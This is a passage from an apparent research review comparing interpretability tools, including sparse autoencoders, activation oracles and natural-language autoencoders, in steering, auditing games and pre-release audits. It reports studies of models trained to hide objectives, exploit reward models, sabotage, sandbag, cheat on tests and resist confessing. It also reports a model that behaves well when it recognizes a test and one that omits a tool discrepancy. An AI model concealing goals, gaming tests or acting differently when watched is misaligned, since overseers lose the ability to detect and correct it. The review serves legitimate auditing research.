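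It is unclear how far this result applies to SAEs in general. Smith and colleagues suggested that "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would be of little use to a sparse probe. Alternatively, the model might represent the right concepts, but the SAE might have failed to learn them. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to find and remove misleading patterns in the training data that the linear probe might otherwise have learned.

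Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority after considering their own probing results alongside the 113-dataset study, AxBench and Farrell and colleagues' weak results on unlearning. They said that the probing results alone would not have changed their direction. They thought researchers had probably invested too much in SAEs, but did not call them useless. The evidence was not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda helped write both the Smith report and the 113-dataset study. However, AxBench came from a different group and reached a similar result.

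### DeepMind's case for practical tasks

By December 2025, the DeepMind team had turned this experience into a general approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers choose an important safety problem, find a task on today's models that stands in for it, and judge their methods by success on that task. It advises starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing more complex ones only if those fail. The team had also become less hopeful about explaining whole networks. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

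The approach can also test understanding. Researchers can try to discover a hidden goal that others trained into a model, or predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively. In both cases, an explanation has to lead to a correct answer, which researchers can check without knowing the model's true features.

The team gave an example from Anthropic, whose researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from behaving differently when it recognized a safety test. The best method they found was a steering direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did not beat it, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

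Practical tasks can mislead researchers too. The team pointed out that a lie detector could score very well by catching only models that openly write "I should lie now", and still miss a model that lies strategically. The team also conceded that for some problems, only very limited tasks are possible with today's models, and recommended waiting for more capable models in most such cases. Open Philanthropy's argument for intermediate goals applies to these problems, and the pragmatic approach has no better way to measure progress on them in the meantime.

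### Choosing better latents for steering

One defense of SAEs is that AxBench used the wrong latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished latents that detect something in the input from latents that affect what the model writes. For example, one latent in Gemma-2-2B was active on the word "primary". When the researchers increased its strength, the model eventually began repeating "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school", instead of writing about the concept. Another latent made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

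Arad and colleagues find latents of the second kind by calculating an output score. They list the words that a latent's direction should make more likely, strongly activate the latent on a neutral prompt such as "In my experience," and measure how likely the model then is to output one of those words. This takes one run of the model per latent and no labeled data. The table gives AxBench steering scores for Gemma-2-9B.

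| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only latents with high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But part of the improvement came from rerunning the experiment, before they selected any latents. At layer 31, the rerun alone raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, and selection added only 0.083. They say the rerun may have used different instructions, or the grading model may be inconsistent. At layer 20, selection accounted for most of the gain.

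The new averages also leave out every concept whose latent had a low output score, while the baselines' averages include all 500 concepts. There may be no suitable latent for the concept a user wants to steer toward, whereas a prompt can name any concept. The result shows that some latents steer well and that researchers can find them with little compute, but not that SAEs can steer toward most concepts as well as ReFT-r1 can.

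Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed the descriptions of the latents. They matched latents to users' topic tags, such as "baseball", on Stack Exchange posts and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. With these labels, SAE steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, but not to prompting. It nearly matched prompting on the grade for including the concept, so the remaining gap was mostly in instruction-following and fluency.

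This comparison also favors SAEs because Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts that fitted the latents and took the LoRA score from the original AxBench concepts instead of running LoRA on the new ones. Prompting did better on the new concepts too, which suggests that they were easier and that LoRA might also have improved. Jørgensen and Hansen also questioned AxBench itself, because the grading model sometimes gave a 0 for the concept when the answer clearly included it. In a small trial with students, they found no clear evidence that the grading favored one method over another.

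Later work has combined many latents instead of using just one. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, showed that the usual way of ranking latents misses useful ones. When they replaced half of the 100 top-ranked latents with random lower-ranked ones, steering sometimes improved. They then added latents whose directions were similar to those of the top-ranked ones. This raised one SAE method's success rate at making Llama 2 7B's answers less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3%. A direction based on average activations reached 67.9%, and a probe reached 71.4%. Most gains from adding similar latents were smaller, and on one Gemma task the direction based on averages still beat every SAE method.

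*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) applies AxBench's scoring to a different task, steering answers toward six levels of thinking, from remembering facts to creating something new. Its method, which also works on sparse latents, scored highest on five levels, but on one of those it beat a method without sparse latents by only 1.399 to 1.389.

These results rebut the objection that SAE latents are inherently bad for steering, since carefully selected latents can outperform activation directions chosen in other ways. They don't rebut the stronger objection that prompting works better. Arad and colleagues found prompting still well ahead, as did Jørgensen and Hansen, and Liu and colleagues compared their method only with other forms of steering.

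### Finding concepts nobody labeled

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) largely accepts the negative results but argues that SAEs were tested on the wrong tasks. In probing and steering tests, the researcher starts with a concept and uses the method to detect or produce it. Labels or instructions can specify that concept directly, so an SAE adds little and may even lose information, because its reconstruction is imperfect. But when a researcher doesn't yet know which concept matters, an SAE can provide a list of candidates.

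The position paper's main example is a study by Rajiv Movva, one of its lead authors, and others on why some news headlines attract more readers. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. They compared these hypotheses with ones from other methods, including prompting a language model directly and grouping headlines by topic. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful.

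This supports the defense better than examples of interesting latents would, because it includes outside baselines. It also shows why an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in monitoring. Once a latent suggests a hypothesis, researchers can label the headlines themselves and test the hypothesis without the SAE, but if a developer uses the same latent as an alarm, every case it misses is a failure.

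DeepMind's team reached a similar view. It described SAEs as a powerful tool for discovering unexpected things, but thought that researchers with a specific concept in mind would do better to collect examples of it. So critics and defenders now disagree more about how much SAEs' abilities matter than about what those abilities are. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reasonably think the most important problems involve known concepts. AI safety includes problems that involve known concepts, such as blocking requests for help with weapons, and problems that don't, such as looking for unsuspected harmful tendencies.

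However, a simpler method may also make discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to examine a well-known dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to bad grammar but was often active on sentences labeled grammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. The researchers later found that an ordinary logistic regression probe also revealed the labeling problem, although the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabeled sentences.

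Smith and colleagues had a similar experience with their data on harmful requests. A latent that responded to question marks led them to notice that only the harmless examples included questions, so a detector could have learned to treat questions as safe. They weren't sure they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues had found such patterns with a probe by looking at the texts that activated it most strongly, but only after they had learned from an SAE what to look for. Their result shows that researchers can reproduce these discoveries with a probe, but not that they would have made them without an SAE.

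The defense is also limited because checking hypotheses exposes false leads but not missed concepts. If an auditor searches an SAE's latents and finds nothing about deception, the model may still be deceptive, because the SAE may not have learned the concept or the auditor may have overlooked its latent. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by implanting behaviors in test models and measuring how much an SAE helps investigators.

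## Audits of models trained to hide a behavior

An auditing game tests whether investigators can find a problem in a language model without being told what it is. One team trains a hidden behavior into the model, and another team examines the model and reports what it finds. The first team scores the report, and can measure how much a tool helps by running the game with and without it. Researchers call the trained models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of other species.

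### The 2025 game and its sparse autoencoders

Several later auditing games build on one that Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. Their model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers had made up documents claiming that reward models gave high scores to dozens of habits that users did not like, such as adding chocolate to recipes or ending answers with film recommendations. The model adopted these habits and concealed the reason. Investigators had to work out the aim behind the habits as well as notice them, and three of the four human teams did so.

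*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that teams in the game identified the objective by inspecting which sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents were active. This supports the view that SAEs can help people discover a concept nobody has labeled. It doesn't show how much SAEs helped, because the teams also had other techniques. There were also only four teams, and if three of four succeed, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

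The SAEs had an advantage too, because their training data included the made-up documents. A developer auditing its own model could do something similar, but an outside auditor probably couldn't. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the test model from Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with a public SAE that had not been trained on the documents. Simple black-box methods failed to reveal the objective. But among the 20 most active latents, the researchers found one that activated when the model recommended a film, gave a country's population in parentheses or used needless decimals.

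The researchers knew the answer when they found this latent. In the original Llama model, it responded mostly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, so an investigator who didn't know the answer might have dismissed it. The researchers did not run an auditing game with the new model and said they were unsure whether the latent would have helped a team.

### Replacing human teams with AI agents

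Human games are hard to repeat, partly because players learn the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that auditors differ in skill and that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible. The games also take a lot of time. In a later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the investigators had 240 person-hours to examine five models. Because there was only one investigating team, the researchers could offer no statistical guarantees. To compare 13 sets of tools with 16 teams each, an organizer would need 208 teams for every test model, and none of them could have seen that model before.

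AI agents can start each attempt with no memory of the last one. Anthropic gave an investigator agent the 2025 game, and it found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. But Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be too high. Agents also fail in ways that people don't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool may help an agent more or less than it helps a person.

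In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which made the task easier.

### How AuditBench works

AuditBench covers 14 behaviors, such as always flattering the user, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behavior, for 56 in all. They taught the behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it, then gave the model either lighter or stronger training against confessing.

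The investigator is an AI agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It can chat with the test model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to submit ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Another language model checks whether any of them is right. The investigator makes 16 attempts on each model with each configuration, for 896 runs per configuration and 11,648 in total.

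Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, since a list with one correct guess and nine false alarms counts as a success, though a developer would have to investigate all ten. The score therefore measures whether an investigator finds a useful lead, not whether it can reach a firm conclusion. The score can also understate an investigator's ability, because an investigator gets no credit for reporting faults that were already in the original Llama model.

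The table gives success rates over all 56 models from the latest version of the study.

| Configuration | What it adds to chat | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batch text completion | The model continues up to 100 pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Batch user sampling | The model writes the user's next message in up to 100 conversations | 53.2% |
| Batch prefilling | The model continues up to 100 answers whose opening words it didn't choose | 51.6% |
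| The same three methods, one prompt at a time | The investigator writes each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Records of earlier automated tests of the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A second answer, with the model steered toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, a helper model writes the prompts. These three black-box tools had the highest success rates of all.

### Results for white-box tools

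AuditBench includes five white-box tools. Two of them steer the model, one toward honesty and the other toward the kind of answer it gives after a confession-like opening. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) tool lists the most active latents on 50 general prompts, with descriptions. The logit lens shows which words an activation partway through the network would make most likely if the model stopped there. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

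The average effect of these five tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the test model.

| How the model learned the behavior | Training against confessing | Change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lighter | Up 6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Example conversations | Lighter | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

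Across all four classes of model, the tools' average gains and losses relative to chat alone almost cancel out, but the tools differ widely. Honesty steering did far worse than chat alone, and the other four tools averaged about 3 points better. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any class of model.

The white-box tools didn't meet Schmidt Sciences' demand that they outperform methods without access to a model's weights. Even on the class of models where white-box tools helped most, the batch black-box tools did better, with batch text completion reaching 86.6%. No tool of either kind helped much on the hardest class, models that had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. On that class, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points.

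SAEs did help in individual cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator identified this behavior in one of 16 runs. The SAE tool listed latents for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy, and the investigator succeeded in eight runs. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 each with batch prefilling and batch text completion.

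This case shows that an SAE can point an investigator in the right direction, but it is weak evidence about how often that happens. Sheshadri and colleagues picked it as an illustration from hundreds of combinations of model and tool. The model was also one of 12 on which they had tuned the tools, including the filter that selects which latents the investigator sees. In their other illustration, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Batch user sampling helped where none of the white-box tools did, because the model wrote user messages that claimed to come from Anthropic employees.

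### Why good evidence doesn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool without an investigator. In one test, a language model read all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses. In another, a judge who already knew the hidden behavior decided whether each piece of output pointed to it. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to improve the investigator's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

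Investigators often underuse good tools. When the agent had the one-at-a-time version of text completion, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of runs. With that version, the agent succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviors that the batch version reliably revealed in document-trained models. Both versions exploit the same weakness in the test model, but the batch version automates more of the investigator's work. That difference raised overall success by about 23 percentage points.

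A tool can also distract an investigator from an approach that was working. With the Petri records, the agent noticed in 41 of 64 runs that a model deferred to users who were wrong, up from 17. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering caused a similar problem, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

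Finally, recognizing evidence for a known answer is easier than working out the answer from the evidence. On the model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE tool listed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. A judge who knew about the cheating would see the connection at once, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested whether the model wrote code just to pass the given tests.

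### What a tool's own score can predict

Benchmarks such as SAEBench score only the tool, so they can't detect any of these three problems. Suppose a tool produces good evidence on 80% of test models, investigators notice that evidence 60% of the time, and half of those who notice it guess correctly. The tool then leads to success on 24% of models. Improving the tool so that it produces good evidence on 90% of models raises the success rate to 27%. Presenting the original tool's evidence better, so that investigators notice it 90% of the time, raises the rate to 36%.

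Petri and honesty steering both lowered the success rate, whereas this example assumes that a tool never does harm. A tool's own score may therefore not even predict whether the tool will help or hurt. Sheshadri and colleagues warned in their summary that evaluating auditing tools in isolation may give a misleading picture of how useful they are in practice.

They still used such evaluations to design their own tools, because running the full investigator for every design choice would have cost too much. This is reasonable because the evaluations can rule out bad designs. If a tool's output contains no trace of the hidden behavior, no investigator can find it there. A good result only makes the tool worth trying with an investigator.

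Uplift also depends on the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how the tools are packaged may matter less as agents become more capable. A stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might use the plain tools more often and connect the programming latent to the cheating. It might also find more behaviors through chat alone, leaving less for any tool to add. Researchers would have to rerun AuditBench with new investigators to know which effect is larger.

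AuditBench can't show whether SAEs with better SAEBench scores give more uplift, because it used only one public SAE. To find out, researchers could give the same investigator several SAEs with different scores and see whether its success rate rises with the score. The investigator would have to use each SAE in the same way, or differences in setup could hide the effect.

### Traces of narrow training

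The main objection to these games is that the test models may be too easy to audit. Researchers usually implant a behavior by fine-tuning a finished model on a large amount of material about one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can make the behavior unusually easy to find by examining the model's internals.

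They ran 33 test models and the original versions of those models on 10,000 unrelated web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in activations:

δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

Here h_before is the original model's activation and h_after is the fine-tuned model's activation on the same token. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the average difference over random web pages translated into words such as "culinary", which suggests that training had changed the model even where baking didn't come up. When the researchers added this difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

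An AI agent given these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. When every training text shares a subject, a model may learn to favor that subject all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behavior less well.

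A harmful tendency that developed during ordinary, varied training might leave no such trace, so a white-box tool could do well in a game and fail on a real model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their test models may be easier to audit for this reason. Their investigator didn't compare the test model with its original version, so it couldn't read the trace as directly as Minder and colleagues' agent could.

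Narrow training may help black-box tools as well. Batch text completion was especially effective on models trained on documents, probably because these models tend to write similar documents when they continue plain text. The ranking of tools in AuditBench might therefore change on more realistic models. But if the test models are unusually readable, white-box tools that add little there have even less chance of working on models with fainter traces.

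### How much the training method matters

Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection with support from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. They used seven training methods to give each of 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a model could be easier to audit just because it shows its quirk more often. AuditBench doesn't control for this, so some of the differences between its four classes may reflect how strongly the models show their behaviors.

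Even when the quirks were equally strong, results varied widely between training methods, and the order of the methods changed from one quirk to another. Models that acquired the quirk during a realistic training stage, instead of through extra fine-tuning afterward, were often among the hardest to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues trained another 96 models on the answers of a model that already had the quirk or one instructed to display it. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in models trained on those models' answers, possibly because the second model learns from natural-looking answers and never sees the odd material used to train the first.

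Szablewski and colleagues' results contradict Minder and colleagues on the remedy of mixing in unrelated data. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and had almost no effect in four. The disagreement isn't settled, partly because some of the added data contained many duplicates. SAEs gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. The models had only about a billion parameters each, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones.

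Narrow training can also make a behavior harder to read. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reexamined 19 of these models and found that many had lost general abilities. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and their ability to chat (0.61). A white-box tool could therefore score badly because training had damaged the test model. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data arbitrarily and recommend blending the trained model's weights with the original model's, which preserves more of its abilities but can weaken the implanted behavior.

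In an early version of AuditBench, some models finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply as well, which could distract an investigator from the real target. Sheshadri and colleagues traced the fault to an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst case, the share of answers with the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. The three retrained models they checked kept about 95% of the original model's ability to follow instructions.

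Another objection is that an implanted behavior may be only a reflex. *Did you lie?* (2026) examined seven families of public test models and found limited evidence that most of them held a belief that drove the behavior. This matters most for lie detectors, because a model that repeats a trained falsehood without believing otherwise isn't lying. Sheshadri and colleagues have some evidence that their own models were aware of their hidden behaviors, because the models often described them before being trained not to confess. But a model could also have learned to give that description without the description affecting the behavior.

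Implanted behaviors also tend to stand out as concepts unrelated to the prompt, such as AI regulation in a model that has only been asked about its goals. The cause of a natural behavior is often in the prompt itself, and *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) found no uplift from SAEs or activation oracles on natural behaviors.

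## Evidence from behaviors that were not planted

A developer auditing a real model has to explain behavior that nobody put there on purpose. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools help explain such behavior. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), collects odd behavior from a model's answers to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find out what causes it. They chose three tools that had helped investigators in earlier auditing games, but none of them helped in this test.

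### How CHIVE investigates a behavior

CHIVE takes most of its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. It has no list of behaviors to look for and works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. A screener, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviors that occur in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether an answer shows the behavior.
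3. An investigator agent, also Opus 4.6, thinks of possible causes and tests them with about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the model answers 30 more times, and another AI model applies the same yes-or-no question to every answer.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. Karvonen and colleagues keep investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

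In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

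Other edits narrowed down the cause. Gemma still made the mistake 57% of the time with the names "upper" and "lower", but only 20% of the time with "range" and "offset". Removing the rest of the script didn't help, so the surrounding code was not the cause. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters did lowered the error rate only to 73%. Gemma was apparently relying on names that suggest the limits of a range instead of following the arithmetic.

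Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effect of each edit as ground truth, not the investigator's written explanations, some of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. This gives them an answer key for an ordinary model, without planting anything in it, for about $2 per investigation. But the key covers only what changes the model's behavior, not what happens inside it.

### The prediction test and its three tools

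To test the tools, Karvonen and colleagues turned the edits into claims, for example that renaming the parameters would change Gemma's error rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims in between. The false claims are plausible because each describes a cause the investigator had thought worth testing. The final set had 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

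An AI predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and a claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. It works either from the text alone or with up to five uses of one tool:

- The activation oracle answers a question about the activations in a passage. The predictor chooses both the passage and the question.
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words without needing a question. The predictor chooses up to 32 tokens at a time.
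- The sparse autoencoder (SAE) tool lists the 15 most active latents on each chosen token, with their descriptions.

NLAs are the newest of the three. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes this error small, on average over many activations:

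L = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. An NLA has to describe an activation in a few short paragraphs, much as an SAE has to use a few latents. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance. As with SAEs, reconstruction is only a proxy, and no term in this formula rewards true descriptions. NLAs usually get the general subject right, but they often invent details, such as naming a historical source that the text never mentions.

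Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a model with an implanted behavior, the hidden objective from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. AI agents given an NLA found the objective more often than agents without one, and some did so without access to the model's training data. SAEs trained on the same general text did not reliably help.

### What the predictors gained

The table gives results for the claims about Gemma. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

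| Predictor | Text alone | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool raised any predictor's score, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini clearly worse. The tools didn't help Opus on Qwen3-8B either. Karvonen and colleagues then varied how often the predictor could use a tool and how many tokens it could examine, and had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on better instructions and settings for each tool. None of this helped, so a careless setup is an unlikely explanation. Bias against the tools is also unlikely, since Adam Karvonen led the work on activation oracles and the other three researchers helped develop NLAs.

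With the NLA, the predictor, Opus, more often concluded that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on claims where that was correct, but fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit changed the behavior. Overall accuracy works out to about 73.5% without the NLA and 71.5% with it.

One reason is that the NLA's descriptions almost never stated a cause. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 true claims and found only three (0.6%) for which the descriptions explicitly identified the edited part of the prompt as the cause of the behavior. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated information the predictor already had from the conversation. Adding them to the text-only prediction raised the score by just 0.001.

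The NLA's descriptions improved predictions in some individual cases and worsened them in others. In one case where they helped, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, as the best choice for building a chatbot. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if reminded that a chatbot must answer in natural language. The descriptions gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can write from models that can't, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

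In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. With only the text, the predictor correctly predicted that changing the default would have an effect. With the NLA's descriptions, it wrongly predicted no effect, because the descriptions mentioned famous streamers and xqc is one.

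### How far the result extends

The predictor could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out steering and activation patching because an intervention is close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. This excludes some of the most direct ways to find a cause. For instance, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, and it usually answered with an even number when the user asked for an odd one. They edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalized, converted the edited text back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often. CHIVE therefore can't show whether such interventions would help an investigator more than editing the prompt.

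The task is also a proxy. Nobody needs the prediction for its own sake, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues argue that using a proxy is largely unavoidable, because a test needs answers that someone can check, and interpretability matters most when there is no other way to check the answer. Failure on this task is a good reason to distrust a tool, but only if questions with checkable answers are similar to those without. CHIVE covers only causes that an edit to the prompt can reveal, and a model's hidden goal might not depend on any particular words in the prompt.

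Most importantly, misreading parameter names doesn't involve concealment. Narrow fine-tuning may make implanted behaviors unusually easy to read, while CHIVE's behaviors may be unusually hard to read because their causes blend in with the rest of the prompt. Dangerous concealment that developed during ordinary training might not resemble either kind. It might also be too rare for CHIVE to detect, since CHIVE skips any behavior that occurs in fewer than 30% of answers.

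CHIVE gives the predictor both the behavior and a possible cause, so it tests whether a tool helps to judge a hypothesis but not whether it helps to come up with one. Supporters of SAEs and NLAs often say these tools are best at suggesting hypotheses, and the most prominent examples of this come from developers' assessments of their own models.

### Signs that a model recognizes a test

In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a model before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a leading model's internals. The main concern was that the model might behave well only because it recognized that it was being tested.

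Anthropic used an SAE to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, the latents whose activity had grown most included ones for fake, fictional or machine-generated text. Researchers then ran the model on 100 such scenarios, such as one where it could delete evidence before a compliance check. It never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time it said the situation looked like a test.

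The researchers steered the model away from 14 directions related to tests or fiction, one at a time. Ten were SAE latents, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. With the most effective directions, the model misbehaved in 8% to 9% of the scenarios, though most directions had a smaller effect or none. Steering away from ten random latents caused no misbehavior. These results suggest that the model's good behavior depended partly on recognizing the tests. But the highest rate was still below the previous model's 11%, and in scenarios about financial crime, steering never caused misbehavior.

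Black-box testing had already revealed the basic problem, because the model kept saying that it was in a test. Fortune (2025) reported that an outside tester, Apollo Research, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Steering added an estimate of how much the awareness affected the model's behavior. Steering with random latents was a useful control because it showed that not every disturbance of this size causes misbehavior. But this control only compares steering directions with each other, so it doesn't show whether an audit needs interpretability to reach such an estimate. A black-box audit with more realistic scenarios might have produced a similar one.

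An NLA later provided evidence that a model was aware of being tested without saying so. For each Opus 4.6 answer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens and checked whether any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of answers had such a reference, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Among ordinary coding conversations, the share was 4% (2 of 50), and both were about designing tests.

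The researchers couldn't directly check whether the model believed it was being tested, so they checked whether the NLA's measure of that belief changed as expected. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in every one. They acknowledged that asking the model afterward whether it had been in a test might also work, but they preferred the NLA partly because a deceptive model could lie. That reason is plausible, but a developer still wouldn't know how much more the NLA would find. On an evaluation that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, reading the model's answers revealed awareness of the test more often than the NLA did.

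### Explanations for strange answers

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the cause wasn't clear from the answers. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker long before it replied. Researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data. This is strong evidence for their hypothesis because the confirmation didn't depend on the NLA.

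In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had computed the answer while reading the question and relied on it rather than the tool's result. Another white-box method, which traces how latents affect the output, supported this account.

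Karvonen and colleagues tested whether one could think of these explanations without an NLA. They described four behaviors from the NLA paper, including these two, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, without mentioning the causes. Both models' training data predates the paper, so they could not have memorized the answers. For every behavior, the cause found with the NLA was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the switch to Russian, Opus 4.1's first three guesses included that cause in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5's did in six.

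This is the closest thing to a black-box comparison for these cases, but the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes and may have unintentionally included helpful details. It also produced a list of guesses rather than a diagnosis, and an NLA might have helped the researchers decide which guess to check first. CHIVE tests a similar skill, and the NLA gave no uplift there.

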